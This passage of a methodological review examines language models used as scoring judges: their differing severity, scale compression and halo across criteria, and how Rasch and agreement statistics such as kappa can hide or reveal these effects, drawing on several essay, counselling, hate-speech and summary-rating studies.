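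The human marks in the two collections differ in quality. Every ASAP essay has two independent marks from trained raters. Essay-BR has one set of marks per essay, from evaluators at websites where students submit practice work, and no record of who marked what. A severity of 100 points on the Brazilian essays therefore means 100 points below those websites' marks, which may be too high or too low. The 219-point spread between judges does not depend on the websites' marks.

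The judges were six Claude models from Anthropic, three Nova models from Amazon, two Llama models from Meta, and Qwen3-32B. Only 11 of the 12 scored the English essays, because the provider cut off access to Claude Sonnet 4 between the two rounds. The project cost about $460. Each reply was limited to 100 tokens (pieces of words), so the judges had no room to reason in writing before giving a score. A judge that did so might be more or less severe.

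Both collections are public, so the models may have been trained on the essays. Sunkavalli asked 11 judges to continue essays from each collection, given the first 150 words, and compared the results with the originals. None showed signs of having memorised the text, but this kind of test is weak.

Sunkavalli fixed the hypotheses and decision rules before collecting the data, and amended them once before computing any of the planned statistics. The evidence for this order is the author's own version history. The files reached a public registry only after data collection, so no outside party can confirm when the plan was final. However, several of the registered predictions failed, and Sunkavalli reports those failures prominently, so selective reporting is less of a concern.

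Under the registered rule, a judge counted as different from the human reference if its severity was more than 0.3 logits from zero and its 99% confidence interval excluded 0.1. Eleven of the 12 judges met both conditions. The exception was Nova 2 Lite, whose severity was 0.28 logits.

### Very different severities, similar correlations

| Judge | Average difference from human marks (points) | Correlation with human marks | Quadratic weighted kappa |
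|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +30 | .50 | .38 |
| Nova 2 Lite | −23 | .50 | .33 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | −40 | .53 | .38 |
| Qwen3-32B | −55 | .49 | .24 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −56 | .51 | .36 |
| Nova Pro | −63 | .51 | .31 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −101 | .51 | .32 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | −127 | .55 | .36 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −137 | .52 | .32 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −147 | .56 | .35 |
| Nova Lite | −148 | .47 | .18 |
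| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −189 | .53 | .25 |

The 219-point spread averages about 44 points for each of the five criteria, slightly more than one step on the rubric. Resampling the essays gives a 95% interval of 212 to 226 points, but this accounts only for the choice of essays. A different dozen models could have a much wider or narrower spread.

Llama 4 Maverick and Claude Sonnet 4.6 have the same correlation with the human marks, .53, although their average scores are 149 points apart. The formula for the correlation explains why this can happen:

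$$r = \frac{\sum (x-\bar{x})(y-\bar{y})}{\sqrt{\sum (x-\bar{x})^2 \sum (y-\bar{y})^2}}$$

Here $x$ is the judge's mark for an essay, $y$ is the human mark, and $\bar{x}$ and $\bar{y}$ are their averages. If a judge takes 100 points off every essay, its average also falls by 100, so $x-\bar{x}$ and $r$ don't change. Halving the distance between each of the judge's marks and their average doesn't change $r$ either, because the factor of one half cancels. Rank correlations also stay the same in both cases, since the order of the essays doesn't change.

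Quadratic weighted kappa, a common measure of agreement in essay scoring, penalises each disagreement by the square of its size. It does respond to severity, as we can see by writing it in terms of averages and variances:

$$\kappa = \frac{2 s_{xy}}{s_x^2 + s_y^2 + (\bar{x}-\bar{y})^2}$$

where $s_{xy}$ is the covariance of the two sets of marks and $s_x^2$ and $s_y^2$ are their variances. Suppose the judge and the human both have a standard deviation of one grade and their marks correlate at .5. With equal averages, kappa is .50. If the judge is one grade harsher, it falls to .33. But it also falls to .33 if the averages are equal and the judge's marks spread only 38% as widely as the human's. A low kappa can therefore come from severity, from scale compression or from a poor ordering of the essays, and the number alone does not identify which.

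The audit has examples of this ambiguity. Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 both have a kappa of .36, though Opus 4.5 is 71 points harsher. Qwen3-32B is almost exactly as severe as Sonnet 4.5, but its kappa is only .24.

The judges' correlations with the Brazilian reference marks fall in a narrow band, .47 to .56, partly because random error in the marks lowers every judge's correlation with them. On the English essays, the best judge on each set correlated with one trained rater at .51 to .69, and the two trained raters correlated with each other at .62 to .77. On set 8, the best judge agreed with a rater's ordering better than the other rater did.

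Severity can also give a judge a large error even when it orders the essays well. Sonnet 4.6 had the largest root-mean-square error of the 12 judges, 243 points. Removing its average difference of 189 points leaves $\sqrt{243^2 - 189^2}$, or about 153 points, the smallest remaining error of any judge. Llama 3.3 70B had a much smaller total error, 183 points, but almost none of it comes from severity, so 181 points remain. Sonnet 4.6's small remaining error does not prove that it is the best at telling essays apart, because marks that vary little also leave smaller errors.

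Sunkavalli also predicted that correcting for severity would change which judges rank highest by kappa. The test estimated each judge's severity on half of the essays, subtracted it from the scores on the other half, and compared the rankings. Sixteen pairs of judges swapped places, but the largest swap was .029 in kappa, below the .107 needed to exceed chance. This is weak evidence that severity does not affect such rankings, because the kappas of all 12 judges span only .20 and the test could detect only changes at least about half that size.

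### English essays and the human yardstick

On the English essays, every one of the 11 judges scored below the trained raters on every set.

| ASAP set | Average judge below human marks | Harshest to most lenient judge | Gap between the two human raters | Judge standard deviation divided by human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24% | 33% | 0.7% | 14.6 |
| 2 | 14% | 22% | 0.8% | 11.0 |
| 7 | 31% | 15% | 0.8% | 7.6 |
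| 8 | 8% | 23% | 1.0% | 8.7 |

The first three columns of figures are percentages of each set's score range. Comparing the spread of 15% to 33% among judges with the gap of about 1% between humans exaggerates the contrast, because the highest and lowest of 11 raters will usually be further apart than two raters. If all raters' severities came from the same normal distribution, the expected range among 11 would be about 2.8 times the expected gap between two. Sunkavalli therefore also compared standard deviations, which do not grow with the number of raters in this way. The standard deviation of severity was 8 to 15 times as large among the judges as among the humans.

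A standard deviation from two raters is very uncertain, since any two people may happen to be equally severe. Luck is an unlikely explanation here because the gap is so small on all four sets, but that doesn't show that 1% holds for trained humans in general. In Eckes's German exam, two trained raters would have differed by 26% of the score range on essays of the same quality, as much as many of these judges do.

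A few models also account for much of the spread. On set 1, Haiku 4.5 scored below the humans by 42% of the score range and Nova 2 Lite by only 9%. The other nine judges fell between 20% and 27%. Because these nine are harsh by similar amounts, comparing them only with each other would miss most of the error in a student's score.

That shared harshness can decide whether a student near the pass mark passes. Sunkavalli set a pass mark of 4 out of 6 on set 1 and treated the second rater's decision as correct. Essays that the second rater passed and the first rater failed made up 4% of the total. The corresponding share was 66% for the median judge and ranged from 11% to 86% across judges.

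### Harsher with strong essays than with weak ones

The judges averaged 62 points above the human marks on the weakest fifth of the Brazilian essays, as ranked by human mark, and 216 points below them on the strongest fifth, which looks like strong scale compression.

Random error in the human marks would produce some of this pattern through regression to the mean, even with perfect judges. Suppose two essays both deserve 700 points, but the human evaluators give one 600 and the other 800. A judge that gives both 700 will seem 100 points too generous with the first and 100 points too harsh with the second. The Brazilian collection has no second human mark to correct for this error, so Sunkavalli treats the figures of +62 and −216 as upper bounds.

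The English essays allow a better check. Sunkavalli grouped them by the first rater's mark and measured the judges against the second rater. The second rater's errors are unrelated to the grouping, so a lucky mark from the first rater doesn't create a false gap between the judge and the reference. A negative slope means a judge becomes harsher relative to the second rater as essays improve.

On sets 1 and 7, all 11 judges had negative slopes. The median slope was −0.72 points on set 1, where scores span 5 points, and −3.28 on set 7, where they span 12. The slopes were positive when the first rater replaced the judge in the calculation, so the method itself does not produce the negative slopes. Set 2 showed no compression. On set 8, where scores span 25 points, the median slope was +2.04, so the judges spread the essays out more than the human rater did.

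Sunkavalli did not test why the sets differ, but the judges' overall harshness may be the reason. Compression was strongest on set 7, where the judges averaged 31% of the range below the humans, and next strongest on set 1, where they averaged 24% below. It was absent on set 2, where the gap was 14%, and reversed on set 8, where it was 8%. A harsh judge has less room to mark down a weak essay than a strong one. On a scale from 1 to 6, an essay that deserves a 2 can lose only one point, while one that deserves a 6 can lose five. The Rasch model predicts the same narrowing near the ends of the scale.

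Some of the apparent compression on sets 1 and 7 may therefore arise because harsh judges cannot score weak essays below the bottom of the scale. Four sets are too few to confirm this, and they differ in other ways. Set 8, for example, has long narratives and a much longer scale than sets 1 and 7. A negative slope also shows only that judges underrate weak essays less than strong ones, not that they overrate weak essays.

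Whatever the cause, adding the same number of points to every essay in a set like 7 would still leave the best writers' marks too low, even if the correction were right on average.

### Milder findings on Chinese exam tasks

Jiao, Song and Lee reached a more favourable view of language model raters in *Comparing Human and AI Rater Effects Using the Many-Facet Rasch Model* (2025). Thirty American college students of Mandarin each wrote two stories and two emails for tasks from the Advanced Placement (AP) Chinese exam. Ten models and two certified human raters scored the 120 texts from 0 to 6. The researchers treated differences under 0.3 logits as negligible and concluded that most models had no serious severity problem. They supported the use of GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They caution in the journal version, *Evaluating Rater Effects of Large Language Models in Automated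 Essay Scoring* (2026), that the sample is too small to rank models.

The models' overall severities ranged from −0.37 logits for GPT-3.5 to 1.25 for Gemini 2.0, and the two humans were at −0.81 and −0.20. Zero on this scale is the average of all 12 raters, ten of which are models, so a model close to zero may still be far from the humans. Eight of the ten models are over 0.3 logits more severe than the midpoint between the two humans, and none is more lenient than that midpoint.

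In this study, the models' average marks across the four tasks ran from 2.52 to 3.62, a spread of 18% of the score range, which is within the 15% to 33% that Sunkavalli found on English essays. The two human raters differed by 7% of the range, compared with about 1% in Sunkavalli's study. By the same comparison of standard deviations, the models here varied in severity about as much as the humans did, whereas Sunkavalli's models varied 8 to 15 times as much. The two studies therefore found roughly similar differences among models, but not among trained human raters.

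One model accounts for nearly half of the spread. Without Gemini 2.0, the range of averages falls from 18% to 10%.

*Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory*, by the same three researchers, seems to support the milder view more strongly. It compares seven of the models with the two humans, evidently on the same 120 texts, so it is not independent confirmation. The variance component for severity was 0.036 among models and 0.091 among humans for the stories, and zero and 0.096 for the emails.

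Although those components are small, the models did disagree about how harshly to mark individual tasks. A separate component measures how much a rater's severity changes from one task to the next, and for the emails it was 0.188 among models and 0.004 among humans. In the average marks that Jiao and colleagues report, GPT-3.5 was more generous than GPT-4o on the first email task (4.30 against 2.93) but harsher on the second (3.13 against 3.77). Differences like these largely cancel in an average over tasks, which leaves little consistent severity to measure.

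Adding the two components gives the variation in severity on any single task. For the emails, it is 0.188 among models and 0.100 among humans. For the stories, it is 0.106 among models and 0.091 among humans. A student who answers only one task would therefore not benefit from the models' smaller severity component. The human figures are rough because they come from only two people.

The models also disagreed more than the humans about which students wrote best. With two raters and two tasks of each type, the generalizability coefficient was .81 for humans and .71 for models.

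This dependence on the task contrasts with the Brazilian audit, where changes in severity from question to question made up only 1.0% of the variance. The instructions may explain the difference, since Sunkavalli used the same Portuguese instructions for all eight questions, whereas each AP Chinese task had its own instructions and sample responses. A model could have been harsher on one email task because of that task's examples. Since each model gave only one set of scores per text, the data cannot separate such an effect from random variation between runs.

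The harshest model's severity also seems to depend on which set of scores the researchers used. For six models, the average marks in the generalizability study and the Rasch study match to within a tenth of a point. For the seventh, evidently Gemini 2.0, the average over the four tasks is about 2.8 in the generalizability study and 2.5 in the Rasch study.

### A match on average, and differences by criterion

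*Judging the Judges*, presented at the American Educational Research Association's meeting in April 2026, used a many-facet Rasch analysis to compare a language model with a human expert in scoring English school essays. It found no overall difference in severity, and the model's scores agreed well with the expert's. But the model was more lenient on the development of ideas and harsher on language conventions, and these differences offset each other in the total. If a school reported only total scores, the model would look interchangeable with the expert, although students with good ideas and poor spelling would get different feedback from the two on what to improve.

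This result concerns one model and one expert, and its conference abstract gives neither the model's name nor the number of essays. It can show that a model may match a human's overall severity, but not how often that happens.

Jiao and colleagues also found that severity changed with the criterion, but not in the same direction for every model. DeepSeek V3 was lenient on task completion, at −0.30 logits, and severe on language use, at 0.54. Gemini 1.5 was more severe on task completion, at 0.53, than on language use, at 0.10. Several of the ten models did not share DeepSeek's pattern of being strict about language and lenient about content.

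Apart from the choice of human raters, differences in the instructions are the most likely reason the results differ. In the AP Chinese studies, the models received sample responses for every score level, along with advice such as giving a 3 to a student who describes only three of the four pictures. These examples tie each score to actual work, so they may make the models' scores more similar to each other. They may also bring the models' scores closer to those of one human rater, who prepared the examples and also gave some of the marks used as the reference. Sunkavalli's judges received a rubric but no sample essays. None of these researchers scored the same essays both with and without examples, so the size of the effect is unknown.

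The studies also use different models. Sunkavalli used none of the models that Jiao and colleagues used, and the ten models in the AP Chinese study belong to earlier generations than most of the judges in the Brazilian audit. A difference between the studies could come from the models, the instructions or the students, and comparing the published results cannot separate these causes.

### Counselling sessions that every model overrated

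Models are not always harsher than people. Kiuchi, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026), in *Distinct Profiles of Run-to-Run Score Reliability and Expert-Panel Alignment*, compared four models from 2026 with 15 counselling experts. Both groups scored 18 Japanese counselling sessions in which one AI model played the counsellor and another the client. Eight to ten experts rated each session on five scales from 1 to 5, and each model scored every session three times.

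All four models gave higher scores than the expert panel for overall quality and for "softening sustain talk", which is how well the counsellor responds when a client gives reasons not to change.

| Model | Overall quality | Softening sustain talk | Average over all five scales |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | +1.53 | +1.18 | +1.04 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | +1.93 | +1.50 | +1.08 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | +1.17 | +0.93 | +0.49 |
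| Claude Fable 5 | +1.37 | +0.99 | +0.69 |

Here the shared error is larger than the differences between models. On overall quality, the four models averaged 1.5 points above the experts but were only 0.76 points apart. Replacing one model with another, or averaging all four, would have left scores more than a point above the experts' scores.

On other scales, some models scored close to the panel. Opus 4.8 differed from it by −0.08 on encouraging the client to talk about change and by −0.02 on partnership. A single severity correction for Opus 4.8 would therefore be too small for overall quality and too large for partnership.

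The evidence for overrating is much stronger for overall quality than for sustain talk. The experts barely agreed on sustain talk (a single expert's reliability was .03) because the simulated clients put up little resistance and gave the counsellor few chances to show the skill. A single expert's reliability was also low for overall quality and the other three scales, at .20 to .26, but averaging the panel's scores raised reliability to between .79 and .84. The researchers did not train the experts to a common standard, so the average is a professional opinion rather than a certified score.

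In their written reasons, the models often praised a respectful tone, orderly structure and quick progress toward a plan. The experts put more weight on emotional depth and objected to counsellors who gave advice too early.

These different priorities changed how the sessions ranked as well as how high they scored. In one comparison, GPT-4-turbo played the counsellor with either a minimal instruction or a detailed procedure to follow. The experts' average score for overall quality was 3.22 with the detailed procedure and 2.39 with the minimal instruction. Both model judges scored the minimal instruction higher, GPT-5.5 by 4.61 to 4.14 and Fable 5 by 4.44 to 3.97. Subtracting a constant from either model's scores would correct the average, but the counsellor that the experts considered worse would still score higher.

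### Hate speech on a scale set by people

Hate speech ratings provide a firmer human reference. Sachdeva and Boudol (*Rating the Raters*, 2026) used 70 social media comments, each with more than 200 human ratings. The comments came from a collection of 50,070 that 11,143 people had rated. Nine models answered the same ten questions about each comment, such as whether it insults or dehumanises a group. The researchers fixed the comment scores and question difficulties at the values estimated from the human ratings, and estimated only the models' severities and the thresholds between answers.

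A higher score on this scale means a more hateful comment, so a rater with low severity rates comments as hateful more readily. All nine models had lower severity than the median human, ranging from −0.18 logits for GPT-5.4 to −1.27 for Llama 3.3 70B. Between two adjacent answers, Llama 3.3 70B had about three times the odds of GPT-5.4 of choosing the one that rated the comment as more hateful.

The usual agreement statistics were still high. The average weighted kappa between the models and the median human answer was at least .70 on every question and reached .92 on whether a comment was respectful. A reader would have little reason to suspect from these figures that all nine models leaned the same way.

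The models' severity varied by question. All nine were more likely to apply the general label "hate speech" than their overall severity predicted, but most were less likely to say that a comment dehumanised people, called for violence or called for genocide. One comment swore at an immigrant and told them to learn the language; 65% of the human raters but only 22% of the models judged it dehumanising. Sachdeva and Boudol think that the models read the extreme questions more literally than people do, and suspect that safety training makes the models more likely to use the general label.

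In a larger set of 33 models, those that scored higher on an index of general capability tended to be more severe, meaning they condemned comments less readily (the correlation was .52). Models from the same provider could still differ widely in severity. Sachdeva and Boudol suggest that changes in post-training, the spread of reasoning models and better judgment may explain the trend. All three developed over the same period, so a correlation across released models cannot separate their effects.

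## Halo across separate criteria

A student who receives five separate marks for an essay expects to learn its strengths and weaknesses. If the judge let one overall impression influence every mark, the five marks contain little more information than a single mark would.

Common measures of halo include the average correlation between a rater's marks on different criteria and how little those marks vary from criterion to criterion (Eckes and Jin, 2022). In Sunkavalli's audit of 12 judges, the average correlation between a judge's marks on the five Brazilian criteria ranged from .48 to .79. The human marks for those essays correlated at .64, and the trained raters' marks on the English essays at .54 to .74.

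Neither statistic separates halo from real overlap, because even an error-free judge would give good writers high marks on several criteria. A judge with halo can also match the true correlation, because halo raises the correlation and random errors lower it. Something close to this happened with Zhu's artificial science answers. The correct verdicts on different checklist items had an average correlation of .098, and so did the judge's verdicts, even though its errors were clustered.

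### What the Rasch model leaves unexplained

Sunkavalli estimates halo from standardized residuals, which measure how many standard deviations each mark lies above or below the mark the many-facet Rasch model predicts.

Suppose a judge gives an essay 5 for organisation, 5 for spelling and 4 for argument, when the model expects 4.2, 4.0 and 3.4, each with a standard deviation of 0.8. The residuals are 1.0, 1.25 and 0.75, so the judge was more generous than expected on all three. One essay like this means little. But if high residuals on one criterion go with high residuals on the others across hundreds of essays, something beyond the essays' estimated quality connects that judge's marks. With five criteria there are ten pairs, and the halo estimate for judge $j$ is the average of their correlations:

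$$\text{halo}_j = \frac{1}{10}\sum_{d<d'} \text{corr}(z_{jd},\, z_{jd'})$$

where $z_{jd}$ stands for the judge's standardized residuals on criterion $d$.

This removes the correlation that comes from some essays being better than others, but some legitimate correlation can remain. A judge may have good reasons to rate an essay higher than the panel does, and the judge's residuals for that essay will then be positive on every criterion. Some criteria, such as grammar and spelling, may also be closely related in ways that the model's single quality value for each essay doesn't capture.

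### Two comparisons with opposite results

The preregistered comparison measured the judges' halo on the Brazilian essays and the human raters' halo on English sets 7 and 8, because only those two sets have human marks on separate traits. The judges' average halo was .264 and the pooled human figure was .148. The difference of .116 exceeded the .10 margin Sunkavalli had set for calling the judges' halo larger.

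That narrow pass depends on how the human raters are averaged. The raters of set 7 had almost no residual halo, while those of set 8 had .26, and eight of the 12 judges were below .26. The plan also did not specify whether the average judge or each judge had to exceed the margin, and only five judges exceeded it individually. The criteria, the language and the students also differed.

After an independent reviewer objected that the judges and human raters had used different instruments, Sunkavalli collected 7,700 more replies in which the judges marked sets 7 and 8 on the same traits as the human raters. Sunkavalli then fitted the model to the judges' and humans' scores together.

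| Essays | Raters in the model | Judges' halo | Human halo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brazilian | Judges and human marks | .15 to .49, mean .264 | .48 |
| English set 7 | Two humans only | | .00 to .07 |
| English set 8 | Two humans only | | .26 |
| English set 7 | Judges and two humans | .07 to .36, median .19 | .36 and .47 |
| English set 8 | Judges and two humans | .27 to .58, median .37 | .53 and .59 |

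On the shared instrument, no judge showed more halo than the human rater who showed the most. On set 7, no judge showed more than the other human rater either, and on set 8 only Nova Pro and Qwen3-32B fell between the two. Sunkavalli treats this check as replacing the first comparison but considers the question unresolved, and admits that a clear failure of the original prediction might not have led to a second check.

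### How the other raters change the estimate

The human marks on sets 7 and 8 were the same in both analyses, but their measured halo rose from at most .26 to at least .36. This is probably because the statistical model estimates each essay's quality from the raters included in the analysis. With only two raters, each rater's overall impression makes up half of the estimate, so much of it disappears from the residuals. With 13 raters, one person's impression hardly affects the estimate, so nearly all of it stays in the residuals.

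A simplified calculation shows how large this effect can be. Suppose a rater's mark on each of five criteria is the sum of the essay's true quality, the rater's overall impression of that essay, and a separate error for each criterion. If the impression and the separate errors have equal variance, the rater's deviations from true quality correlate at .50 across criteria. If we instead estimate quality by averaging all the raters' marks, the same marking behaviour gives a correlation of .29 with two raters and .48 with 13.

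The joint analysis has a problem of its own, because 11 of its 13 raters were language models. Suppose the models also share an opinion of each essay that the humans do not hold, with the same variance as the other two parts. The models' deviations from true quality would then correlate at .67 and the humans' at .50. But the estimated quality would move most of the way toward the models' shared opinion, so the analysis would give .48 for the models and .62 for the humans, making the humans appear to have more halo when they have less.

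Language models do seem to share opinions of this kind. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared automatic judges with human labels on seven sets of work rated on ordered scales. On all seven, the judges agreed more with one another than with the labels. For learner essays, the average weighted kappa was .38 between judges and .18 between judges and labels. Noise in the labels could explain part of that gap. In the audit, the first comparison probably understated the humans' halo and the second may have overstated it, so neither can be used to rank humans against models on halo.

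This makes it hard to call halo a trait of a judge. Adding other raters to the analysis can change a judge's halo figure even when its marks stay the same, and the median judge had about twice as much halo on set 8 as on set 7. A fairer test is whether judges in the same analysis rank in the same order for halo on different sets of essays. There is a little evidence that they do. Nova Pro and Qwen3-32B, the two judges with the most halo on set 8, were also among the four highest on the Brazilian essays, at .38 each.

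On the Brazilian essays, halo differed greatly between model generations for two of the developers. It fell from .38 in Llama 3.3 70B to .16 in its successor, Llama 4 Maverick, and rose from .25 in Amazon's Nova Lite to .49 in Nova 2 Lite. All six Claude models had halo between .15 and .22. Even if each model has a stable level of halo, that level can't be reliably predicted from the model's developer.

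### Scoring each criterion in a separate call

Halo is easier to test by changing how the judge works while keeping the essays the same. In the main audit, each judge wrote all five marks in one reply. A language model writes its output in order, so each mark can influence the ones after it. Sunkavalli had six cheaper judges mark 125 of the Brazilian essays again with a separate call for each criterion, 3,750 calls in all. Median halo fell from .31 to .16, and halo fell for five of the six judges.

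The essays' real strengths and weaknesses were the same both times, so they cannot explain the fall in correlation. This is better evidence of halo than any of the audit's comparisons with humans, because it shows that marking the criteria together affects the marks. Some of the fall may be noise, though, because the five calls vary randomly and independently, which lowers a correlation even if the judge's overall impression affects the marks as much as before. The remaining .16 could come from an impression the judge forms afresh in each call, or from a reasonable difference of opinion with the panel.

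In *Differentiation of Illusory and True Halo in Writing Scores*, Lai, Wolfe and Vickers found evidence of halo in human raters when one person marked several criteria. They compared six groups of raters who marked responses to an expository writing task. Four groups each marked only one criterion, one group marked several, and one gave an overall mark. The results also suggested that the marks on separate criteria measured at most two distinguishable qualities, so removing halo would not make every criterion informative.

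Scoring each criterion separately does not necessarily make a judge more accurate. Rao and Callison-Burch ran three language model judges with one criterion per call and with the whole rubric at once. They used separate calls for their main results because earlier work recommends them to reduce halo. The choice changed individual figures but none of their main conclusions about accuracy, shared errors and cost. They did not measure halo, so separate calls may have reduced it without improving the judges' agreement with people. Separate calls are still a sensible default when students will see the individual marks, since the extra cost is modest. Rao and Callison-Burch note that costs rise far less than the number of calls.

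### Nearly identical criteria on Arena-Hard Auto

*When Judgment Becomes Noise* (Feuer, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) reports much higher correlations on Arena-Hard Auto, a benchmark of 500 difficult user questions in which a judge compares each model's answer with a baseline answer. Four judges, including GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-R1-32B, rated the answers for correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style, then gave an overall verdict. In the first of several settings, rank correlations between most pairs of criteria were above .93. Feuer and colleagues call this "factor collapse" and conclude that the judges cannot meaningfully distinguish the criteria.

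The choice of models could have produced much of this correlation. The 12 models in that setting ranged from OPT-125M, a tiny model from 2022, to GPT-4. A very weak model's answers are likely to be incorrect, incomplete and badly written at once, so a careful human would also give highly correlated marks. The rubric also links some criteria. It includes a statement that short answers typically score higher on correctness, and repeats this for conciseness. It also counts following the user's style instructions as part of correctness.

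Halo is also a poor explanation on its own because the five criterion scores did not always predict the overall verdict well, as they should if one overall impression determined every score. They explained 74% of the verdict's variance for GPT-4o-mini, but at most 13% for DeepSeek-R1-32B without written reasoning. DeepSeek's figure may be low partly because, in the first setting, the software could not extract about 13% of its ratings and recorded them as "no preference".

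Feuer and colleagues also had judges rate each criterion separately. The scores changed dramatically, but the ranking of the models stayed largely the same, which they take as evidence that scoring everything together did not cause the problems. But a test for halo needs to check whether the correlations between criteria fell, and a stable ranking does not show that. Zhu's general advice to compute a statistic on correct verdicts as well as on the judge's would help here. If human ratings of the same answers also correlated at .93, the cause would be the benchmark's models and criteria. Without such ratings, the correlations show that the five scores are largely redundant on this benchmark, but not that the judges have halo.

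### Criteria that are hard for models or for people

Judges that score each criterion separately can still find some criteria much harder than others. In the news summary study, Cong and colleagues gave their 17 open-weight models one criterion per prompt. They then measured "residual hardness", the average size of the raters' residuals for summary $i$ on criterion $d$:

$$H_{id} = \frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{r \in R} \left|\,y_{rid} - \hat{y}_{rid}\,\right|$$

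Here $R$ is the panel of raters, $y$ is the actual rating and $\hat{y}$ is the rating expected under the Rasch model. Halo is about whether a rater's residuals correlate across criteria, while hardness is about how large the residuals are on one criterion. A case counts as hard if its hardness is above the median for that panel.

| Criterion | Hard for humans | Hard for models |
|---|---|---|
| Factual consistency with the article | 50.8% | 74.7% |
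| Coherence | 57.3% | 34.8% |
| Relevance | 43.0% | 41.6% |
| Fluency | 48.9% | 48.9% |

The models had the most trouble with factual consistency, while people had the most trouble with coherence. Across all 6,400 combinations of summary and criterion, difficulty for humans and difficulty for models correlated at only .145. The gap on factual consistency was still 26 percentage points between the three human experts and the seven largest models (7 to 14 billion parameters), so the small models don't fully explain it. Much larger models might do better.

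Cong and colleagues suggest that checking claims against the article is hard for a model, while coherence leaves human raters more room to apply their own standards. The first explanation fits their finding that the number of digits and negations in a summary helped predict which consistency ratings would be hard for models but easy for people. The prediction was weak, though, as the classifier ranked a case of this kind above a case of another kind 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

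A large residual can come from a correct rating as well as a mistaken one. The statistical model gives each summary only one quality value, so a fluent summary with a false claim has a fairly high expected rating for consistency. A judge that notices the false claim and gives a 1 will have a large residual, and so will a judge that misreads the article. The results show that language models and people diverge most on consistency and coherence, but only checking the ratings against the articles could show who was right. The results also count against the idea that these language models apply one overall impression to every criterion, because that alone would not make consistency so much harder for them than coherence.

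### Strengths and weaknesses within one essay

Researchers usually validate separate marks by correlating each with human marks for the same criterion, but a judge can do well without distinguishing the criteria. Bannò, Knill and Gales (2026) show this in *Towards Self-Referential Analytic Assessment*, using 140 English essays that 80 trained raters had each marked overall and on ten aspects. They kept the 12 raters whose marks fitted a Rasch model on every aspect and used the model to calculate average marks adjusted for severity.

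The adjusted overall mark had a rank correlation of .993 with complexity of language, .982 with logic and .976 with willingness to communicate. Averaging 12 raters removes individual quirks but not a halo they all share. The raters had to give the overall mark first, which may have encouraged such a halo.

GPT-4.1's marks for the overall quality of an essay predicted the human marks for separate aspects better than its marks for those aspects did. Its overall marks correlated with the human marks for complexity at .927, compared with .848 for its complexity marks. For willingness to communicate, the figures were .910 and .340. A developer who chose a prompt by these correlations would choose the one that asks for overall quality, which gives no separate information about each aspect.

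Bannò and colleagues propose comparing each student's marks with one another instead. They put every aspect on a common scale with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, giving a standardized mark $z_i$ for aspect $i$. They then subtract it from the student's average over all ten aspects, $\mu$:

$$\Delta_i = \mu - z_i$$

An aspect is a relative weakness if $\Delta_i$ is at least one standard deviation (calculated across the essays) above zero, and a relative strength if it is at least one below. If a judge gives every aspect the same standardized mark, $\Delta_i = 0$ throughout and no aspect counts as a relative weakness or strength. Any severity that is constant for an aspect cancels out of $\Delta_i$.

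The researchers scored three models and one human rater on how well they identified the strengths and weaknesses shown by the adjusted human marks. The measure penalizes false alarms more than omissions, and random guessing would score about 12.

| | Weaknesses | Strengths |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 33.7 | 32.0 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 30.9 | 35.6 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 28.3 | 31.8 |
| One human rater | 31.4 | 34.6 |

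Bannò and colleagues conclude that models tend to be better than a single human rater at finding weaknesses and worse at finding strengths. The averages support this only for GPT-4.1. Llama 3.1 has the opposite pattern, and most of the differences are small. The comparison also favours the human rater, because that rater's own marks are part of the reference.

All the scores are low, partly because the differences within one student's profile are small and easily lost in rating error. The overall mark and the separate aspects correlate at .976 or more. The average of two human raters still beat all three models overall.

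GPT-4.1 scored 74 for finding strengths in complexity, compared with 42 for the human rater. But it scored only 16 for finding weaknesses in willingness to communicate, where the human scored 33. A school could reasonably try GPT-4.1 for feedback on complexity and leave comments about willingness to communicate to a teacher.

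## Property preferences estimated from judges' choices

A few thousand choices between two responses are enough to estimate which properties a judge favours, such as length, accuracy or a friendly tone, although they don't measure its severity. The claim that fine-tuning hardly changes a judge's preferences comes from a study of this kind, *Dissecting Human and LLM Preferences* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2024), which compared 32 language models.

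### From choices to weights

In one of Li and colleagues' conversations, a user asked for a day's itinerary in Paris with vegan meals and no museums. Response A took 102 words. Response B took 346, included a museum, and recommended a vegan bakery that is not a vegan bakery. To analyse such a pair, the researchers code each property as +1 if A has more of it, −1 if B has more, and 0 if they are equal. Logistic regression then finds the weights that best predict the judge's choices across all the pairs:

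$$\ln\frac{P(A)}{P(B)} = \sum_i \alpha_i\,\phi_i$$

Here $\phi_i$ is the code for property $i$ and $\alpha_i$ is the judge's weight for it. The table applies invented weights for two judges to four of the differences between the Paris itineraries.

| Property | Code | Judge X's weight | Judge Y's weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer severe errors | +1 | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| Clearer | +1 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Longer | −1 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
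| Richer in information | −1 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Sum of code × weight | | +0.4 | −0.5 |
| Chance of choosing A | | 60% | 38% |

The codes are the same for both judges, yet X would probably choose A and Y would probably choose B. (The user chose A.)

A single weight $\alpha$ converts to a probability, $1/(1+e^{-\alpha})$. If two responses differ only in length, judge X picks the longer one 62% of the time and judge Y picks it 69%. Length matters less when other differences already strongly favor one response. If judge X would otherwise pick a response 88% of the time, being longer raises that only to 92%.

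The coding discards the size of each difference. Li and colleagues count a lead of one point on their 0-to-3 ratings the same as a lead of three, and they count a difference in length only when the shorter response has fewer than 70% as many words as the longer one.

### Fitting the properties together

Counting how often a judge picks the longer response is simpler than fitting a regression, but the count can be misleading. Suppose a judge's choices depend only on information, with a weight of 1, so that it picks the more informative response 73% of the time. If the longer response has more information in 80% of pairs and less in the other 20%, the judge will pick the longer response in 0.8 × 73% + 0.2 × 27%, or 64%, of pairs, although its weight for length is zero. A regression that includes both length and information can recover the zero weight, because it uses the pairs in which the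 longer response has less information.

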